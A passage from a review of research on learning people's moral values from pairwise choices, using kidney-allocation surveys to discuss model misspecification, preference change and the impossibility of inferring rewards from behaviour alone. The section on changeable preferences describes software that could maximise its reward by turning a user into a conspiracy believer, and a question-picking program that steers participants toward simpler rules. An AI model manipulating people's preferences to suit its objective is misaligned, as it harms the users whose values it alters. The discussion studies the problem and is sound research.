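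In further simulations, Flanigan and Si let the learner choose up to 100 questions, each time picking the one that would probably be most informative. They compared ordinary forced answers with answers that could include "conflict" and "indifference". With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used these reports had an error in the weights below 0.05 (out of a possible 2) after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for the learner with forced answers. A learner that threw out every undecided answer did worst, at 0.34, because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample.

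Merging conflict and indifference into a single "undecided" answer made almost no difference to the speed of learning. It also made little difference whether the learner knew the thresholds beforehand or had to estimate them. Forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

The size of the advantage depends on generous assumptions. The simulated people gave noisy forced answers but never made an error about whether they were indifferent. Flanigan and Si point out that the benefit may shrink when the learner cannot choose the questions. In the kidney surveys, the non-repeated questions were mostly random, and many would have been too lopsided to leave anyone undecided.

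### "Undecided" as a way out

People may also use an undecided option to avoid the effort or discomfort of choosing. Flanigan and Si name this as a limitation but have no data on how often it would happen. Willingness to use the option varies. In the second study by McElfresh and colleagues, 26 of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin never did so in 40 questions, and the researchers left those 26 out when fitting the models.

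Avoidance would mislead a learner that takes each report at face value. Suppose a person values a dependant at ten years but finds it painful to turn anyone away, and so answers "undecided" when five extra years compete with a dependant. The learner from the example above would infer that a dependant is worth at most 7.5 years, which rules out the true value. If forced to answer, the person would have chosen the dependant, in line with their actual values.

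A survey can follow each undecided answer with a forced choice and repeat the pair on another day. People who are avoiding the question should keep picking the same patient, while people with no leaning should vary, unless they break ties by a fixed rule. To catch that exception, the survey could ask why the person was undecided, with separate answers for a trivial difference, strong reasons on both sides, missing information and a wish to leave the matter to chance. Each follow-up takes time that could have gone to another pair of patients, which reduces the saving that the undecided option was supposed to bring.

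## Moral rules that feature weights cannot express

The Bradley–Terry model requires a utility for every option but does not specify how to calculate it. Learners usually assume that it is a weighted sum of features, such as 0.1 for each life-year plus 0.5 for each dependant. That assumption can be wrong even when the noise model describes a person's errors exactly.

Suppose a person cares whether a patient has dependants, but not how many. Having any dependants adds 0.5 to a patient's utility. At β = 1, this person picks a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with none 62% of the time. The rate is the same for a patient with two dependants over one with none, and the person is indifferent between one dependant and two. If the data contain these three comparisons equally often, the best fit for a single weight per dependant is 0.25. This gives the first dependant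 half its true value and adds 0.25 for the second, which adds nothing for this person.

The fitted model gets some choices backwards. The person would favour a patient with one dependant over a patient with none who would gain four more years (0.5 against 0.4), but the model predicts the opposite (0.25 against 0.4). More answers of the same kind would not correct this. The learner could find the fault by giving each number of dependants its own utility. The noise model would then fit perfectly, which would show that the weighted sum was wrong. No set of utilities would fit someone whose judgements were circular.

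Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, prove which regularities in a person's choices justify each part of the usual model. The table starts with the most basic regularity and gives a kidney rule that violates each one. (The proofs also need technical conditions on the range and continuity of the choice probabilities.)

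| Regularity in the choices | What follows from adding it | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of presentation has no effect, and the chance of picking A over C depends only on the chances of picking A over B and B over C | Each patient has one utility, and the same link function applies to every pair | Compare life gained, but compare waiting times if the gains are within five years |
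| The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone | Utility is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature | Count dependants only if the patient is young |
| Each extra unit of a feature has the same effect | Utility is a weighted sum | Count whether there are dependants, not how many |

### Strict priorities

Some people may rank their considerations instead of weighing them. A judge might give the kidney to a patient who has waited more than five years over one who has not. If both or neither have waited that long, the judge picks the one with dependants, and if they are still tied, the one with no serious crime on record. No combination of lower considerations can outweigh a higher one. Such a rule is called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

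A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order over three yes-or-no features. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 work, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. The weights have to be further apart if a feature can take many values. If two features both vary continuously, no utility function of any kind can represent strict priority between them. Each level of the higher-priority feature would need its own interval on the utility scale, long enough to hold all the levels of the lower-priority one, and the scale cannot fit that many separate intervals.

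Even where the weights reproduce the order, they imply the wrong error rates. Suppose the judge errs 5% of the time, whichever feature decides. At β = 1, the lowest feature then needs a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The feature above it must outweigh it by the same margin, so it needs 5.89. When two patients differ only in that feature, though, a weight of 5.89 implies an error rate of 0.3%. The top feature needs 11.78 to beat both of the others together, which implies less than one error in 100,000 when it is the only difference.

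No set of weights fits every comparison exactly, so maximum likelihood gives the weights that fit best overall. Two patients can differ on three yes-or-no features in 13 ways, ignoring which patient comes first. When a survey includes all 13 equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 3.8, 1.7 and 0.6.

| What separates the patients | The judge's error rate | Error rate the fitted weights predict |
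|---|---|---|
| Waiting time only | 5% | 2% |
| Dependants only | 5% | 16% |
| Criminal record only | 5% | 36% |
| Dependants against criminal record | 5% | 25% |
| Waiting time against both others | 5% | 18% |
| All three favour the same patient | 5% | 0.2% |

The fitted weights favour the same patient as the judge's rule in all 13 cases, so software that used them only to choose between such patients would follow the rule. But anyone who read the weights as a description of the judge's values would wrongly conclude that the judge barely cares about criminal records. The judge acts on them 95% of the time when they are the deciding feature.

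The problem in this example is the noise model, not the weighted sum. If the learner allows a 10% chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, large and widely spaced weights give an error rate of about 5% in every row. Many sets of weights then fit equally well, so the learner recovers the ranking of the features but not the sizes of their weights, which don't exist for a judge who only ranks. A real judge may make more mistakes on the lower features, because they must first notice that the higher ones are tied. Ordinary weights would describe such a judge better.

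### Rules without exceptions

Some moral rules forbid an option whatever its benefits. A person might hold that a hospital must never transplant a kidney taken without consent, however many years of life it would add. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off against others "protected values", which is also the title of a 1997 paper by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca.

A weighted sum can only attach a finite penalty to breaking such a rule. Suppose the fitted penalty is 5, and breaking the rule in the survey never adds more than ten life-years, which are worth 1.0. The model then predicts that the person will break the rule less than 2% of the time, which may match the answers well. But if taking kidneys without consent would give four patients 20 more years each, the benefit would be 8.0, and the model would predict a 95% chance that the person approves.

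If the person never breaks the rule in the survey, the answers set no upper limit on the penalty, just as they set none on the strength of a profile that never loses. Any finite estimate then comes from another part of the method, such as a cap on the weights. Even sixty refusals in a row don't rule out exceptions, because someone who refuses 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing such a run.

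An infinite penalty would not work either. It would give a slip of the finger a probability of zero, and if both options broke the rule, the learner would have to subtract infinity from infinity. A constraint is more workable. The person first rules out forbidden options and then compares the rest, with a small chance of a slip at either stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention both constraints and lexicographic orders as ways people might combine distinct values before deciding.

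A researcher could distinguish a constraint from a large penalty by varying the benefit of breaking the rule. With a penalty of 5, the predicted rate of violations rises from 2% for a benefit of 10 life-years to 12% for 30 and 50% for 50. If the rule is a constraint and respondents slip 2% of the time, the predicted rate stays at 2% throughout. A flat rate up to 50 life-years would not rule out an exception at 5,000. Respondents also give up nothing by refusing in a survey, so their answers would be weak evidence of what they would do under real pressure.

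People can also set aside a prohibition when the benefit stays the same. In Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment with the man on the bridge, most participants rejected pushing him, but most of a separate group who had first seen a longer list of options accepted it. Many who rejected pushing would probably have accepted it if they had seen the list first. This is evidence that they don't hold an exceptionless rule against pushing, although they may never have regarded their rule as exceptionless.

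### How people describe their own rules

Pairwise answers seldom show which rule produced them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) therefore interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. Participants discussed which features should count, then explained their choices in three pairs of patients. The interviewers built the first pair around two features the participant had called relevant, each favouring a different patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and came from the earlier kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers.

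Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants. One of them explained that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it affects one child or two. Four gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so the briefing may have influenced this threshold.

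Seven participants ignored differences that seemed too small, even in features they cared about. One compared life gained first and considered dependants only if the gains were close. This rule has the same structure as the one that produced a cycle of three patients in an earlier section, so a person who followed it strictly might have no consistent utilities.

Counting points can also produce cycles. Four participants awarded points to each patient in hard cases, and the simplest version gives one point for every feature on which a patient is better. Consider these three patients:

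| | Life gained | Dependants | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient E | 20 years | 1 | 2 |
| Patient F | 15 years | 0 | 6 |
| Patient G | 10 years | 2 | 4 |

E beats F on life gained and dependants, F beats G on life gained and waiting time, and G beats E on dependants and waiting time. Each wins one comparison by two points to one and loses the other by the same score. The participants' own versions were less mechanical. One participant gave extra points for dependants and life gained, which brings the method closer to a weighted sum.

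Some participants said that the importance of one feature depended on another. Two thought that child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. No fixed weight on dependants can express that. Another participant reported giving waiting time more weight in the third pair because the patients were more alike in other respects. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights. When the other features are nearly tied, waiting time is more likely to settle the choice even if its weight never changes, and a person might describe that as giving it more weight.

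Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should count. One had excluded working hours, then found them relevant to quality of life while comparing two patients, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The example suggests that people may abandon a general principle at the first hard case, although excluding a feature is not the same as holding a protected value.

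After the three comparisons, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, and many participants said that adding up weighted features came closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

These explanations may not accurately describe how the participants decided. People can give reasons that did not influence them, and some participants confused how they had chosen with how they thought a hospital should choose. Three comparisons per person are also too few to test whether a stated rule predicts further answers. The interviews show that people describe thresholds, rankings and conditional features, but they do not measure how much error a weighted sum would make.

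### Processing features before comparing them

Cousins and colleagues built models that can express some of these rules. An editing function first converts each feature into a score, which might rise sharply with the first dependant and then stay the same for any others. The model adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals, in one version with the Bradley–Terry formula. For the real participants, one feature could also change how the model scored the others.

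They fitted the models separately to 15 people from the first study by Boerstler and colleagues and 40 from the second. They also tested five simulated judges whose rules followed descriptions from the interviews. They trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated judges |
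|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features, Bradley–Terry comparison | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Additive curves (splines) | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Editing alone probably does not explain the lead of 12 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry in the second study. According to Cousins and colleagues' analysis, logistic regression amounts to a Bradley–Terry comparison of weighted sums, so it is the better baseline for measuring what editing adds. The gain over logistic regression was one point at most for real people and four points for simulated judges, which were designed to use thresholds.

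However, accuracy measures only how often the model gives the higher probability to the patient whom the person chose. In the example of strict priorities, the fitted weights would score 95%, the same as the judge's true rule, even though they predict the wrong error rates.

Cousins and colleagues think the model's main benefit is that it shows what rule a person follows. For one participant in the first study, the first dependant counted for much more than the second, life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependants, and past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of this person's answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression. It also recovered most of the rule of a simulated judge who gave patients one point for having dependants and another for waiting more than six years. No one has tested whether real users would recognise their own rules in such curves.

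More flexible models can also perform worse. In the second study, the spline model, which can fit almost any curve for each feature, did five points worse than logistic regression, probably because it had too few answers per person to learn the curves. Cousins and colleagues limited their own model's flexibility by requiring each score to move in only one direction as the feature increases. This suits life gained, but may not suit body weight. The second study included underweight, normal-weight and obese patients, and the model could not represent a preference for normal weight over both of the others.

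The fitted models still assign each patient one utility, or one for each value of the feature that sets the context, so they cannot reproduce a cycle, whether from counting points or from ignoring small differences. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate transitivity, and ask whether a model that rules this out describes how a person decides or how they would ideally decide.

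### When one case depends on another

Researchers who ask which of two patients should get a kidney assume that the right answer does not depend on who gets the other kidneys. Suppose one kidney becomes available on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each day, one patient from group 1 and one from group 2 need that day's kidney, and the two are alike in every other way. A judge wants each group to get one kidney.

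The judge can't say which group should get Monday's kidney without knowing which gets Tuesday's, because the judge wants each group to get one. If an even split is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, giving Monday's kidney to group 1 rather than group 2 gains 1 when Tuesday's goes to group 2 and loses 1 when Tuesday's goes to group 1, so the average over the two cases is zero.

Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable if the answer it favours in one case can reverse depending on what happens in other cases. It is perfectly inseparable if the evidence for the two answers balances exactly, as it does here. They prove that single-case comparisons then reveal nothing about how much the priority matters, however many answers are collected and whichever link function is used. The proof assumes that the person considers every possible policy for the other cases and treats them all alike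 when combining the evidence. Under that assumption, the person's answers differ from those of someone without the priority only by a change in β.

This can hide almost everything a person cares about. Suppose the judge puts 90% of the weight on an even split and 10% on favouring group 1, perhaps because a relative is in it.

| Policy | Even split (weight 0.9) | Share for group 1 (weight 0.1) | Total value |
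|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One to each group | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys to group 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each single case, only the wish to favour group 1 affects the answer. Choosing group 1 raises its share by 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the total value. At β = 10, the log-odds are 0.5, so the judge picks group 1 62% of the time. A judge who cared only about group 1 would have log-odds of 5 and pick it 99% of the time. The learner therefore fits the judge's strong commitment to an even split as noise. Software that follows the fitted utilities will give both kidneys to group 1, a policy the judge values at 0.10, compared with 0.95 for an even split.

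A learner can misread a judge's answers when the judge's priorities are inseparable but not perfectly so. Suppose one kidney is allocated on each of two days, and a judge wants 60% of kidneys to go to group 1 and 40% to group 2. The judge might value a policy at minus the sum of the squared gaps from these shares. An even split then has a value of −0.02, giving both kidneys to group 1 has −0.32, and giving both to group 2 has −0.72. If the other kidney goes to group 2, choosing group 1 raises the value by 0.70. If the other kidney goes to group 1, choosing group 1 lowers the value by 0.30. The average is 0.20 in favour of group 1, so a judge who averages the two cases will lean towards group 1 on both days. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers perfectly but leads to giving both kidneys to group 1, although the judge would prefer one each.

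Real respondents may not average over every possible policy. Someone who answers both questions in one sitting might give Monday's kidney to group 1 and Tuesday's to group 2, and a learner could detect the alternation. Another person might assume that group 2 usually loses out and favour it every time. If people imagine different backgrounds on different days, their answers will vary even though their priorities have not changed. Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities may be one source of the inconsistency researchers find in pairwise answers.

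Such priorities are common in ethics and policy. Flanigan and Si's examples include ensuring that nobody receives too little in the long run, and treating two cases alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Keswani and colleagues note that kidney allocation policies generally aim to reduce racial and socio-economic disparities, which depend on the whole pattern of allocations. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the present situation cannot express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise.

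### Asking for the priorities directly

One fix is to include the missing background in the question. For example, researchers could tell respondents that eight of the last ten kidneys went to group 1 and then ask who should receive the next one. The background becomes another feature, and the learner can estimate its weight. This works if a short summary, such as each group's share so far, captures everything the respondent cares about.

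Alternatively, people could compare whole policies, such as giving both kidneys to group 1 or one to each group. The noise model can stay the same, with policies as the options instead of patients. In the example above, the judge would choose the even split almost every time. But with two candidates per kidney, two kidneys allow four policies and 20 allow more than a million, so nobody could compare more than a small sample of them.

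Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities first. A person would describe in words how a decision rule should and should not behave, and the learner would turn each statement into a formula that scores whole policies. The person would then answer pairwise questions and explain the answers, and the learner would add any new priorities and reinterpret the earlier answers. With the formulas in place, the learner would only have to estimate how much each priority matters. Single-case questions still could not reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority, so the method would also need another kind of question. Flanigan and Si have not tested the method on people.

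Turning words into formulas would involve moral choices. "Save the larger group" could mean that a policy is better the more often it does this, or that a single failure makes it unacceptable. The first reading allows trade-offs with other priorities, while the second is closer to a prohibition. Flanigan and Si accept that the person may not know which they mean, and suggest that the learner keep both readings and ask more questions when the difference would affect a decision.

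Asking for reasons may also alter the answers. Two of the interview participants who changed their minds did so when the interviewer asked why dependants should or should not count. A learner that asks for reasons may therefore influence the priorities it is meant to record.

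## Telling a change of mind from an error

Suppose a person answers the question about Patients A and B in five sessions, choosing A in the first two and B in the last three. Software that allocates a kidney on this person's behalf must favour one patient, and which one depends on how the learner counts the five answers.

| How the learner counts the answers | Share for A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
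| Only the first two sessions | 100% | The person prefers A |
| All sessions equally | 40% | The person slightly prefers B |
| Each session twice as much as the one before | 10% | The person clearly prefers B |
| Not at all until the person has seen the inconsistency | None yet | No preference yet |

Keswani and colleagues ask whether software should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, the average of the two or none of these. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed.

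This person may not have changed at all. If their chance of picking A is constant, the ten possible orders of two As and three Bs are equally likely, and two of them contain only one switch. Noise alone would therefore produce a single switch a fifth of the time. More sessions could settle whether the person changed, since ten As and fifteen Bs would fall into two unbroken blocks by chance less than once in a million times. But the learner still wouldn't know whether the change was an improvement.

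Three people could give the same five answers for different reasons. One thinks about what losing a parent does to a child and comes to believe that a dependant outweighs ten years of life. Another gets bored in the third session and starts picking whichever patient has a dependant, because that is quick to check. The third has no view about the trade-off and goes by mood. It seems reasonable to follow the later answers of the person who reconsidered, the earlier answers of the one who got bored, and neither from the one with no view.

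Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their later answers deserve less weight if they were tired, but more if they had worked out what mattered to them. Some existing methods give extra weight to the latest choices, others treat inconsistent answers as noise, and others assume that people are still learning what they want. Each method suits one explanation, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is true of a given person.

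### Unlimited answers would not be enough

Paul Christiano, first author of the video-clip study described earlier, poses the "easy goal inference problem". A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and must find a reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano argues that nobody knows how to do this in general, even though the table removes the need to collect data.

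A learner with this table can predict the person perfectly, and so can imitate them. In the kidney example, it would choose A twice and then B three times. To do better than imitate, it has to know which answers were mistakes. Researchers normally choose between models by how well they predict, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts every answer. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing all their behaviour.

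Choosing a model by how well it predicts real data can even favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model with the right goal could predict less accurately if it were slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal.

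Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work well in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. The learner still needs a theory of mistakes even if the table includes what the person would say after a year of reflection, because it includes many different years of reflection. The person might favour B after a year that began with conversations with patients' children, but A after one that began with survival statistics. The learner would need a reason to trust one of these answers over the other.

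### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove a theorem about this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. The learner knows the behaviour, π, exactly and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy

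$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. One such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Mindermann and Armstrong construct three extreme solutions. In the first, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward for doing exactly what they do. In the second, the person is perfectly anti-rational, wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action. In the third, the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Their proof covers deterministic behaviour, but similar solutions exist for choice frequencies. The table shows them for someone who picks B over A 60% of the time.

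| Explanation | Utility of B minus utility of A | How utility affects the choice | Predicted share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational with noise | 0.41 | Bradley–Terry with β = 1 | 60% |
| Anti-rational with noise | −0.41 | Bradley–Terry with β = −1 | 60% |
| Indifferent | 0 | It doesn't; the person picks B 60% of the time anyway | 60% |

Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The researcher must therefore assume that β is positive to conclude from a Bradley–Terry fit that this person prefers B.

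The mistake could lead to a large loss. Whatever software does on the person's behalf, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour implies a loss at least half the greatest possible under any reward function and any course of action.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with such ambiguity, does not help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A planner and a reward function together determine the behaviour, so the shortest program for the pair can hardly be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three extreme solutions adds only a few instructions to the program for the behaviour, so its complexity is close to the minimum.

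An accurate account of the person would probably be longer, because it has to include the size of each bias in each situation. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for each product (it appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine). Mindermann and Armstrong call this part of their argument a conjecture, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. The argument about the opposite reward is firmer. Changing two signs turns any reasonable account of a person into its mirror image, so the two are almost equally simple.

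The theorem matters because the data do not justify rejecting the explanation that people always choose what they think worst, which nobody seriously believes, and because less absurd explanations raise the same problem. A learner could explain the three choices of B by a high weight on dependants, or by a low weight on dependants plus a bias in favour of anyone described as a parent. Both explanations fit the choices, and many people would find both plausible.

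### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People regularly infer what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a small set into the learner. The theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only to a learner that makes no such assumptions.

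Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. As Shah explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview, they used a neural network as the planner and fitted it together with a reward function to simulated human behaviour. When they trained both only to reproduce the behaviour, the learned rewards were essentially arbitrary. Software that pursued those rewards scored about zero on average by the true rewards, no better than software pursuing a random goal.

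The method needed one of two extra assumptions. One version assumes that people are nearly rational. It first trains the planner to make optimal decisions, then lets it change just enough to match the behaviour. The other version assumes that the learner knows the true rewards in some tasks. The learner infers the biases from those tasks, then assumes the same biases when it infers the rewards in other tasks.

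The second version would require some kidney-allocation questions with known moral answers. A few might qualify, such as a choice between two patients who are identical except that one would gain ten more years of life. But these questions are easy, and a person's errors on them may reveal little about their errors when they have to weigh years of life against dependants.

Modelling a particular bias explicitly can help. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that observes Alice putting off a tedious task for nine days and finishing it on the last possible day. After six days, a noisy-rationality model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it started. A model that allowed for procrastination, in the sense of giving too much weight to the immediate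 future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. But someone had to decide that putting off the task was a weakness rather than a sign of what Alice values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which apparent mistakes often come from sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption would rule out the anti-rational explanation and give more weight to slower answers. The kidney data are a reason for caution about that extra weight. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and Keswani and colleagues found that people with longer average response times on a pair were slightly less stable. A learner that gave slow answers more weight would therefore often be favouring the exceptions. The extra time could reflect more careful thought or hesitation.

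### Moral errors without an agreed standard

In many tasks, something outside the person's choices shows that they made an error. A driver who misses an exit arrives late, and a chess player who overlooks a threat loses a piece. Some moral judgements contain such errors too. A respondent may click on the wrong patient, misread 10 years as 20, or wrongly believe that dialysis works as well as a transplant. But no such check exists for how much it should count that a patient has a dependant, because people disagree about what would make one answer correct.

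Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If A has the stronger claim, the last three answers are mistakes, however carefully the person thought about them. A learner could then treat each answer as fallible evidence of the moral truth. If each answer is independent and right 70% of the time, three Bs and two As raise the odds in favour of B from even to 2.3 to one. The 70% is hard to establish, because a prejudiced person gives the same wrong answer every time, and the learner cannot check the person's accuracy without some other access to the moral truth. A realist might also question why software should copy a person's preferences at all.

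Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would judge or agree to from a suitable standpoint. In versions that start from each person's own values, an error is a judgement that the person would reject by their own standards, so the person can help the learner identify errors. But constructivists still have to explain why one standpoint has more authority than another, since the person might favour A when thinking as an impartial official and B when imagining each patient's family.

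Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*, is the closest thing to a procedure that a survey could follow. A person compares their general principles with their judgements about cases and revises either until they fit together. Someone who thinks parents should get no special priority but has chosen B three times must give up the principle, give up the choices, or find a distinction that reconciles them. There is some reason to think the result represents the person's values, because they have considered the conflict and accept the outcome.

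Mindermann and Armstrong object that reflective equilibrium, like other proposals of this kind, is underdefined and disputed. It does not specify which commitment to revise first or when to stop, so one person could reach different endpoints by different routes. This worry is realistic, because seeing a few dilemmas in a different order changed which principles professional philosophers endorsed. A defender could accept several endpoints and still use the method to discard judgements that do not survive on any route.

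People also disagree about what counts as an error outside morality. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Asking people to identify their own errors therefore gives the learner another judgement that can depend on what was said in the conversation.

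### Preferences that form during the survey

The person may not have had a preference before the survey began, which complicates the task of separating answers that express a preference from errors. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the early 1970s that many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If people were reporting a preference they already had, choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

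On this view, the person may have chosen A twice before they had a settled opinion, and B three times once they had formed one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants' later answers may be better formed for this reason, and that software might have to wait until other participants have formed a preference. But the same theory gives a reason to doubt the later answers, because a different series of questions might have led the person to settle on A.

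Later moral judgements are not generally better considered than earlier ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used three standard measures of thinking style in their dilemma study: openness to evidence against one's own view, enjoyment of hard thinking, and the tendency to check a tempting first answer. None predicted who would change a judgement. Few participants reported changing their minds after thinking or discussion, so they found no support for the idea that reasons drive most of the changes. The sessions were about a week apart, so slower moral change could work differently.

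Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that learners should model the reasons from which people construct preferences. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, combines those evaluations as far as they can, and then acts. In the kidney example, the person might evaluate how much life each patient would gain and how badly each patient's family would suffer. Combining these evaluations might put B ahead or leave the two patients unranked.

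A switch from A to B could begin at any stage. The person might have learned something about the effects of a parent's death, which changes an evaluation. They might have decided that family suffering matters more than they had thought, which changes how the evaluations combine. Or they might have clicked carelessly. The learner has good reason to follow a change that came from accurate new information and to ignore one that came from a careless click. If the person now weighs the same considerations differently, the learner still has to decide which weighting to follow.

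Choices show only the end of this process, so the learner would also have to ask people for their reasons. This raises the same problems as the kidney interviews, where some people changed their views while explaining them and a stated reason may not have been the actual one. The model also shows only where a change occurred, so the learner needs a separate standard for judging whether that kind of change is an error.

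When preferences change through learning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider following the preference the person would have with better information or more thought. They point out that this doesn't help when someone's informed preferences change, for example because the person has deliberately taken up a new way of life, since the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They therefore suggest that software should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy one set of preferences. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person values and does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. For someone who has given two As and three Bs, this probably means asking before acting. That leaves open what a hospital should do when there is no time to ask.

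### Preferences that the software itself can change

A learner may also influence the preferences it is trying to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reward by letting a person's reward function change from one step to the next, partly because of what the learner does. The same event can then be good by the person's old reward function and bad by the new one. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

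In their main example, software can expose Bob to conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Bob initially values this exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at +100. If the software maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time of each exposure, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him. If it follows Bob's initial values throughout, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was a believer at the start, the same rule would keep him a believer, even if he later had doubts.

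Most people would say that Bob's original values should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can support the opposite verdict. If lessons replace the conspiracy theories, and a student hates the lessons at first but is later glad to have had them, the later values seem to have more authority. Since the numbers are identical in both stories, no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

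Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences software should satisfy, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Those held at the end | Ignores objections the person had before the software influenced them |
| Those held at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
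| Those the person would have developed without the software | Rules out helping people to improve their values further |
| Those held at each moment, provided that the software does not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Those held now, with no planning ahead | Makes software less capable and can still reward harmful influence |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
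| All that the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

The first three rules correspond closely to the choices about the five kidney answers. A survey can itself change a person's preferences, so a learner has less reason to treat the later ones as an update than if only outside events had changed them. Suppose a program chooses questions so that it will predict later answers well. Its predictions would be more accurate if participants came to follow one simple rule, and a long run of questions about dependants might lead them to do so. Their answers would then be more stable, but they would not better reflect what the participants valued when the survey began.

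Carroll and colleagues' analysis gives little hope of a single optimal rule for helping people whose preferences change. They suggest designing software to aim for acceptable compromises, like those people reach when they help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Researchers could show people their conflicting answers and ask which ones they stand by. In their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues instead rearranged the repeated questions so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. This made the answers more independent but gave participants no chance to resolve contradictions. Keswani and colleagues suggest telling people about their inconsistencies but did not test this. No published study appears to have shown people their conflicting answers to repeated moral comparisons and recorded which ones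 they kept.

The closest experiment is about gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule.

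Participants were selective about which rules they endorsed. According to the study's appendix, 60% endorsed all six of the main rules, while about 65% endorsed none of Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules. This makes it more credible that people regarded some of their own choices as mistakes. However, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes only a handful of experiments on this question, and notes that some people may keep their inconsistent choices because they consider them rational.

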